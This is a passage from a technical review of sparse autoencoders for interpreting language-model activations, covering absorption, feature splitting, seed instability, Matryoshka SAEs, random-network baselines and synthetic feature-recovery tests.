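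The problem was severe with 5,000 concepts, ten of which were active in each example. A standard SAE activated about 120 units per example, but only about one was correct. A Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, activated the right number of units, but almost all of them were wrong. FISTA's learned dictionary was no better at this size. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.25 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

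The evidence is more mixed for 100 concepts. The Top-K SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary had a recovery score of about 0.87 on new combinations. The SAE's own codes scored no more than about 0.45 in the experiment on training data, so at this size its encoder appears to have been a larger problem than its dictionary.

The failure at large sizes may also reflect a shortage of data. The comparison across sizes used 5,000 training examples, so with 5,000 concepts and ten active at a time, each concept appeared in only about ten examples. With 100 concepts and 100 examples, each concept also appeared about ten times, and FISTA's learned dictionary had a recovery score of only about 0.5. Increasing the number of examples to 1,000 raised the score to 0.98. The simulations do not show whether the larger dictionaries would improve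 as much with more data.

The true concepts in real language models are unknown, so the team could measure only how well the codes support text classification. They used eight datasets and two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA, learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

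On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average advantage over the probe was less than 0.2 percentage points on both models. These results show that FISTA is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions. They are not evidence about new combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. Classification accuracy also doesn't show whether a person could name the units.

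In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give more encouraging evidence about SAE dictionaries. They assume that activations are sparse sums of concept directions, that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry condition, and that the data contain a wide variety of concept combinations. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that reproduces every activation vector exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. They also prove that smaller, approximate dictionaries recover the most common concepts first, provided the sparsity is set appropriately.

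If so, SAEs of different sizes should share many features. In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 also appeared in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their features. This consistency makes it unlikely that the dictionaries are arbitrary, but several SAEs could learn the same wrong directions. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulation, the true directions were known, but nearly all the concepts were equally common, so an SAE had no especially common concepts to learn first.

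### Weekdays and months on a circle

Each concept so far has had one direction, but some features may need several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for such features. It calls them irreducible if no rotation splits them into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude can be split into independent parts, and one that combines separate units for different dog breeds can be split into parts that never occur together.

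They grouped SAE directions by similarity and examined the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months. With $\alpha$ numbering the days from 0 to 6, an ideal version is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

A person can easily interpret a representation that places the days of the week evenly around a circle, although no single direction gives their order. Whether the day counts as linearly decodable depends on what the probe is trained to predict. A linear probe can recover the sine and cosine of the day's angle perfectly, but it predicts the day number with an R² of only 0.66. A linear probe can also identify one particular day. Along Monday's direction, Monday has a value of 1, its two neighbours 0.62 and the other days less, so a threshold can separate Monday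 from the rest.

Training a network to make the day number linearly decodable would therefore penalise the circle and favour a line with Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Using the sine and cosine of the day's angle as the target would preserve the circle, but the developers would have to know in advance that the concept is circular.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a circular representation does not guarantee that a model can do the calculation.

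For the two better models, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as copying in the whole layer from a question about the other day. In Mistral 7B, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

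These interventions show that the circle carries the starting day or month, but they do not show how the model calculates the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the month circle. When they copied the internal result of "6 + 8" into month questions, the model often answered "February". Conversely, when they copied results from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never gave a month.

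The model does the addition using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to decimal arithmetic. The circle for the answer's month appears only in later layers, after the model has calculated the sum. Training the model to form a readable month circle could therefore succeed without affecting the part of the network that does the arithmetic.

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the weekday circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found little sign that they matter. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

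Steering halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations inwards from one of the days, without moving them around the circle towards the other. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues had subtracted the shift that a context caused for all seven days.

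They conclude that the weekday circle consists of seven distinct states, though a concept with only seven values may be unusually likely to appear discrete. The hour varies mainly along a direction almost perpendicular to the circle's plane, so training the model to make the hour linearly decodable could leave the circle largely unchanged.

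## Sparse dictionaries for language-model activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had difficulty with the simulated concepts in the previous section, but researchers had good reason to try them. In several earlier studies, people found sparse codes much easier to read than the dense vectors they encode.

### Sparse coding and word vectors

The method comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a way to describe small patches of natural photographs using only a few active elements at a time. For each patch $x$, they minimised

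$$\Big\|x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The $\phi_i$ are directions learned from the whole collection of patches, the $a_i$ are their activations in this patch, and $S$ is a penalty that favours activations near zero. Although the photographs had no labels, most of the learned directions looked like short edges, each at a particular place and angle. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to similar patterns.

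Later researchers applied the same idea to word embeddings and used the word intrusion task to test the results on people. Klindt and colleagues collect the figures. Murphy and colleagues (2012) compared 300-dimensional word vectors from a standard matrix factorisation with a sparse, non-negative version. Precision on the task rose from 46.33% to 92.33%, so the sparse vectors were easier to read, but the two kinds did about equally well at predicting human behaviour and brain scans. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) applied sparse coding to several existing embeddings. Accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and agreement between the human judges rose from 70% to 77%.

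These are still among the most direct tests of whether sparse activations help human readers. But Murphy and colleagues' vectors were also non-negative, so sparsity may not fully explain the benefit.

### How an SAE works

An SAE replaces the search for each input's code with a single pass through a small network. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form, which has four steps:

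1. The encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix and adds a bias, giving one number for each unit: $p = W_E x + b_E$. There are usually many more units than entries in $x$.
2. An activation rule sets most of these numbers to zero, which gives the sparse code $h$.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as $\hat x = W_D h + b_D$. The columns of $W_D$ are the dictionary.
4. Training adjusts both matrices and biases to lower the loss

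$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

SAEs differ mainly in the second step. Suppose the encoder outputs 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.2 for four units.

- **ReLU** removes only the negative number and keeps the other three. The L1 penalty has to provide the rest of the sparsity.
- **TopK** with $k = 2$ keeps the two largest values, 3.0 and 0.9. It needs no sparsity penalty, but every input gets the same number of active units. BatchTopK relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs.
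- **JumpReLU** keeps every value above a threshold that it learns separately for each unit. With thresholds of 0.5, it also keeps 3.0 and 0.9. Its penalty counts the active units, so training has to use approximate gradients.

The newer rules avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. If a feature's true value is 1, the loss with the penalty is $(1-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is smallest when the activation $h$ is $1 - \lambda/2$. The L1 penalty can also be lowered without making the activations any sparser. Doubling the length of every dictionary direction and halving every activation halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so developers fix the length of each direction at 1.

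*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs on the neurons of a one-layer language model. A human rater scored how well features and neurons could be explained, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron 0. This comparison brought SAEs wide attention.

Later results also favour SAE units over a network's own units. Karvonen and colleagues tested how well a probe could detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, using only the few most relevant units. Raw units in the language model Gemma-2-2B scored 0.65, and every SAE scored significantly higher. Automated interpretability scores are weaker evidence, because SAEs trained on a network with random weights can also score highly, as the next section describes.

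### Absorption

A unit with an obvious meaning can have unexpected exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for SAE units that represent the first letter of a token in Gemma-2-2B. One unit fires on tokens beginning with S, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on "short". Another unit, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead.

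The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $s$ and $t$ be two perpendicular directions of length 1, for "starts with S" and "short". Most S tokens have the activation vector $s$, and "short" has $s + t$. A faithful dictionary has one unit for each direction, so "short" activates both units at 1 and its L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. Now change the second unit's direction to $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ and let the encoder compute

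$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(s\cdot x - t\cdot x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2\; t\cdot x)$$

For "short", the first unit is now 0 and the second is 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect for every token, and the penalty on "short" has fallen to $1.41\lambda$. The "short" unit has absorbed the general feature. Absorption lowers the loss for any $\lambda$ above zero, so more data or a better training algorithm would not remove it.

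Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and left the other two features intact.

The researchers also checked that Gemma uses the information in the absorbing unit. The direction of the "short" unit has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S unit's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating this unit reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other. After the researchers removed the S direction from the unit, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

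They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other language models, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main units are completely inactive and one other unit clearly replaces them.

The S unit would do well in a word intrusion test, since the words that activate it most strongly all begin with S. Huang and colleagues proposed testing neurons on words drawn from their descriptions, but the same test would reveal that the S unit misses "short" only if "short" happened to be among the words. Such a gap is more serious in a unit meant to detect deception, which might fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own unit.

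### Combined and split features

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but independent features can also share one unit. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six units, one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can learn nine units, one per combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty again falls from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$.

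This is the combination code from the invented examples, in which every unit mixes colour with shape. The sparsity penalty favours it whenever the dictionary has enough units. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited units could reconstruct every input perfectly using one active unit per input, yet offer no insight into the model.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad unit with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found that a unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger SAE into units for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Chanin and colleagues found separate units for tokens starting with "l" and with "L". They add units to a probe one at a time and count a split when F1 jumps by more than 0.03.

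A split into lowercase and uppercase is easy to understand, and the narrower units may be more useful. But a researcher who finds only one of them and ablates it will leave the rest of the concept in place.

Other splits have no clear interpretation. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examined how SAEs represent which of two names comes first in a sentence. The SAEs split this two-valued attribute into ten or more units, each active on a small set of sentences with no clear common meaning. The splits were more similar across random seeds and training datasets than chance would predict, so overfitting does not fully explain them. The paper also reproduced the effect in a toy model, where such splits are possible for any L1 coefficient, even with unlimited data. According to the paper, the splits do not necessarily mean that the SAE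 failed, because the sparsest description of the model's activations may not include the order of the names.

### Too few active units

Developers have to choose how many units may be active for each input, and a bad choice can mix features that a better one would separate. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this mixing is worst when the number is too low.

For example, let some texts mention France, others wine and others both, in equal numbers, with a perpendicular direction of length 1 for each concept. An SAE has two units, but only one may be active per text. With the correct directions, it reconstructs the single-concept texts perfectly and misses one concept in the others, so its average squared error is 0.33. If the France direction tilts 32 degrees towards wine, it becomes

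$$0.85\ \text{France} + 0.53\ \text{wine}$$

The average error falls to 0.13 because the improvement on texts about both outweighs the small error this adds on texts about France alone. Training therefore favours the mixed unit.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on 50 simulated features, 11 of which were active on average. An SAE with 11 active units learned all the features exactly. With 5 active units, every unit mixed features together, but the SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 under the same limit. They prove that when too few units are active, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. With 18 active units, some units mixed features, but many were still correct.

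Developers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. In this simulation, that comparison would have led them to reject the true dictionary. Features that rarely occur together are also a problem, because the unit for one acquires a negative amount of the other. For example, a unit for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", which has no sensible meaning.

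The order of training also matters. When the SAE started with 20 active units and gradually moved to 11, it still found the correct features. When it started with 2, it never fully recovered, even though it used the correct number, 11, for the last part of training. The sparsity objective creates the mixed solution, but here the optimisation failed to leave it.

The right number of active units is harder to find in real language models. For SAEs with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, probes restricted to a few SAE units worked best when around 200 units were active. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active units. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks, and found that lower numbers often make units easier to interpret. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task, 25 to 100 worked best, depending on the layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect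 that a single limit can be too high for some units and too low for others, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Different dictionaries from different seeds

SAEs are harder to trust because separate training runs find partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on identical data in identical order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the units of two SAEs one to one and counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of units were shared in SAEs with 32,768 units on the small language model Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

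Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local minima of the loss, since training from different random initial weights can end in different minima. That is a failure of optimisation, but some differences would remain even if training always reached the lowest possible loss. For example, if activations are spread evenly around a circle, three non-negative units with directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on it with at most two active units. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees gives an equally good dictionary, but the nearest directions in the two dictionaries then have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. The dictionaries would count as sharing no features, although they describe the same plane.

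Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for the second explanation. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each unit, counted how many of the other SAEs had a similar decoder direction. They called a unit stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares four types of SAE, each with 16,384 units. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active units.

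| SAE type | Active units | Variance explained | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Of these four, those with better reconstruction have fewer stable units. Training the TopK SAE for longer reduced the share of unstable units, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test is easier, since it ignores the encoder and lets several units match the same partner. The models and dictionary sizes also differ.

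Most of the unstable units matter little individually. Removing them changed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their lower activity. Of their automated descriptions, 38.9% mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable units. As a group, however, the unstable units occupied roughly the same subspace in every run. A simulation reproduced this pattern with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from any seed, but the directions they learned within the plane varied between seeds. The simulation does not prove that all instability in real models has the same cause.

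### Different dictionaries at different sizes

The number of units also affects which features appear. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 units. They inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Units unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so they carried information that the smaller one lacked. For example, the 1,536-unit SAE has a unit for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-unit SAE. When this unit is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than usual, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher.

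Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but many units in larger ones are combinations rather than basic features. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and described each direction with about four of them. It broke a unit for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a unit's parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

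The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary directions, so the parts it found don't fully account for many units. Still, its directions resembled those of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size to suit the task. This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that many features recur in larger dictionaries, since a feature can persist while the units around it split or combine.

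### Matryoshka SAEs and other repairs

The loss causes absorption, so fixing absorption means changing the loss. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced by Bussmann and colleagues, do this by nesting several dictionaries of increasing size. For example, the first few hundred units must reconstruct the activations by themselves, as must a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary.

In the "short" example, suppose the first dictionary contains only the S unit and the second contains both units. If the S unit fires on "short", the first dictionary misses only $t$ and has a squared error of 1. If the S unit stays silent, it misses $s + t$ and has an error of 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the error and reduces the L1 penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1.7. This protection requires the general feature to appear in an earlier group than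 the specific one, because two units that enter in the same group can still form an absorbing pair.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and compared them on eight measures. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 to 200 active units, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight, including absorption and spurious correlation removal. The spurious correlation test starts with a classifier that predicts a person's profession but also relies on gender, then ablates a few gender-related SAE units and measures how much the classifier improves. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than TopK SAEs, so the usual comparison of error and sparsity would have ranked them lower.

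The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs over other types grew with dictionary size. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 units, most other types got worse at isolating concepts, while Matryoshka SAEs generally got better at removing spurious correlations and became only slightly more prone to absorption. But their advantage often disappeared above 200 active units, and on Pythia-160M they were no better than other types at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

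These measures cover few concepts. The absorption score relies on first-letter tasks, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, uses the same tasks to measure absorption and splitting. Spelling provides clear labels, but success with letters may not carry over to a concept such as deception, because nobody has a complete list of its specific cases.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to reduce seed dependence by combining SAEs. They pooled the units of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and remained competitive on Karvonen and colleagues' measures. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one, and selecting for stability does not prevent absorption, because every run may learn it in the same way.

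### SAEs and simple probes on practical tasks

When researchers know which concept they want to detect, a linear probe usually works better than an SAE. In the first-letter task, none of the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma-2-2B, matched the F1 of the linear probes. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two studies from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than supervised methods. One of these, by Kantamneni and colleagues, supplied a benchmark of more than 100 probing tasks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this benchmark and found the best results at around 200 active units.

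They suggest that too few active units may explain some of these disappointing results, including those on steering (covered in a later section). However, their probing results compare SAEs only with one another, so they do not show how much a better setting would narrow the gap between SAEs and ordinary probes. The probe also has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples of the concept and can use every entry of the activation vector. An SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, so its training does not prioritize the concept a researcher later wants to detect.

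SAEs are more useful than probes when researchers do not know what to look for. A probe requires someone to choose a concept and label examples, whereas an SAE produces units that people can inspect afterwards. For example, one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a unit for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description could predict the unit's activity with a score of 0.865. Few people would have thought to train a probe for this concept. However, the SAE trained from a different seed had no matching unit.

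## Testing sparse codes against known features and random baselines

An SAE can pick up patterns that are already in the text, so the high interpretability score of the unit for Supreme Court citations does not show that the language model learned anything about citations. Researchers can check by repeating the experiment on a null baseline, a version with some or all of the learning removed, and seeing whether the scores fall. They can also build artificial activations from known directions and see whether the SAE finds those directions.

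### SAEs on randomised language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with four variants:

- **Step 0** has the weights that the model had before training.
- **Fully randomised** replaces every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. This includes the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.
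- **Randomised except embeddings** keeps the trained embeddings and randomises the other weights.
- **Noise control** keeps the trained weights but gives every token a new random vector each time it occurs, so the model cannot recognise any word.

The team sampled 100 units from each SAE and scored the units' automated descriptions by fuzzing, which tests predictions for individual tokens. On the largest model, scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs on random networks also had similar explained variance, the share of the activations' variance captured by the reconstruction.

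The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. But the interpretability score can also fail to distinguish a poor SAE from a better one. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with far fewer units and only four active at a time had clearly worse reconstructions than the standard SAE but similar interpretability scores.

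### Why a random network can have describable units

One possible explanation is that some units respond to a token whatever it means, which should make their activity easy to predict. In the step-0 model, one unit fired on the word "trainers" in sentences about a tennis club, running shoes and medical simulators. In a fully randomised model, another fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automated descriptions were not always good, however. For example, the one for the "Stark" unit mentioned people with authority over something.

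A random network can preserve token identity because each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which still contains the token's embedding. Multiplying the activations by a random matrix also leaves their sparse structure intact. If the input is $x = Dz$, with a sparse code $z$ and directions $D$, then

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The output has the same sparse code with new directions. The noise control fits this explanation, since interpretability disappeared when tokens had no consistent vectors, even though the weights were trained.

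Real layers are also non-linear, so Heap and colleagues passed simulated data through small random networks. The outputs were still easy to reconstruct from a few active units. Outputs from Gaussian noise inputs were almost as easy to reconstruct, so random networks may also create sparse structure. The team does not determine which effect explains the results on Pythia.

To look for more abstract units, they measured how widely each unit's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a unit's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

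$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A unit that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random models, where units with higher entropy usually had worse interpretability scores. Only the trained models had units with both high entropy and high scores, which suggests that these units represent something shared by many words.

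Entropy is a rough measure of abstraction. A unit that fired on "trainers" only when the word meant shoes would have an entropy of 0, even though it would have to use context. A unit in the arbitrary-sets code could have a high interpretability score and an entropy of 4.3 bits while firing on 20 tokens that have nothing in common.

A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the results valid but partly due to the automated interpretability method. Karvonen and Marks, with other researchers, also repeated the comparison using other measures.

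### Trained and random Pythia-1B on SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 units on one layer of Pythia-1B, using either the trained model or its untrained step-0 version. The trained model's SAEs did much better at sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few units, and at removing spurious correlations, but their interpretability scores were only slightly higher. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their use of detection instead of fuzzing may explain some of the difference from the earlier results. However, Heap and colleagues also tried detection and again found similar scores for trained and random models.

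The trained model also did better than the random one on a test that replaces activations with their SAE reconstructions. The test measures how much closer the model's predictions stay to the original ones than when the activations are set to zero. However, a random model's predictions are essentially random, so a reconstruction has little to preserve.

Sparse probing scores from trained and random networks are also hard to compare directly, because the trained network's activations contain more information about a text's language or subject. A probe on the full activation vector reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the random one, so the random network still preserves much of this information. Comparing each SAE with its own network's raw activations partly controls for this difference. On the random network, the SAEs did about as well as the raw activations or worse.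 In trained networks such as Gemma-2-2B, SAE units detect concepts better than raw units do, so the advantage of SAEs in sparse probing appears to depend on what the network learned in training.

The random network scored higher on targeted probe perturbation. This test ablates the units most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and measures how much more accuracy that class's probe loses than the probes for other classes. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing this score across networks, because probes on the random network start from a lower accuracy.

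*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives another reason to distrust the test. When it ablated 500 units, SAEs on Gemma-2-2B scored worse the longer they trained. When it ablated 50, scores from repeated evaluations of the same SAE had a standard deviation of 23% of their mean. Scores on the test for spurious correlations also got worse during training when that test ablated 500 units, and did so for two of four SAEs when it ablated ten. The trained model's advantage on the spurious-correlation test is therefore weaker evidence than its advantage in sparse probing.

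### Recovering 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They gave each SAE the correct number of units and active units, then looked for dictionary directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to a true feature.

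When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none (3 of 3,200 for BatchTopK), although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version of the test, the most common features occurred in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about three per million. All four SAEs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

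A wrong dictionary can reconstruct well because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. Even among random directions, the closest one to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. If each of 20 directions explained the same share of whatever the previous ones had missed, together they would explain

$$1 - (1 - 0.34^2)^{20} \approx 0.91$$

This estimate is rough, and an SAE's single-pass encoder selects directions less well than a step-by-step search. Still, it shows that an explained variance of 0.67 is possible without any of the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same problem in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose directions one at a time. These SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

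Because some features are much more common than others, an SAE can also explain much of the variance while missing most features. In the realistic version, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. The SAEs recovered mainly common features, so the percentage of features recovered makes their dictionaries look worse than a measure weighted by frequency would. But a researcher looking for a rare behaviour, such as deception, may need the features that the SAE missed.

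The test may also be unusually difficult because the artificial activations had only 100 dimensions. For 3,200 features with 20 active, the compressed-sensing formula gives $20 \ln(3200/20) \approx 102$ dimensions, and in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations reliable recovery took about twice the formula's value. However, the TopK SAE found nearly every direction when the features were equally common, so the number of dimensions does not by itself explain why the other three failed.

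Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger test with more room: 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, compared with the roughly 210 the formula gives, and about 34 features are active at a time. Some features are correlated, and others occur only together with a more general feature. The SAEs have only 4,096 units, because real language models probably contain more features than any SAE has units. No type of SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, despite their poor reconstructions.

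Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same data and found the opposite ranking. With 20 active units, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest dictionary direction was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two papers measure feature recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each SAE unit to a different feature, so features without a unit do not lower the score, whereas Korznikov and colleagues average over every true feature. In their results with 20 active units, the SAEs with higher explained variance also recovered features better, so reconstruction was still useful for ranking them.

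### Freezing parts of an SAE

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could not learn some of their parts. They used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and tried three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
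- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The paper's summary compares the baselines with the fully trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). One causal edit copies unit activations from "Tokyo" into "Paris". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

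These figures come from more than one baseline. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active units. The fourth row is for a frozen decoder whose random directions have the same covariance as real activations, so the decoder contains some information about the data.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one unit | Probing, five units | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
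| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder with matched covariance comes closest to the trained SAE on probing but does poorly on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but falls behind on probing. Across the layers, models and SAE types in the detailed results, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three seeds for each SAE, the other comparisons do not show that the baselines were equally good.

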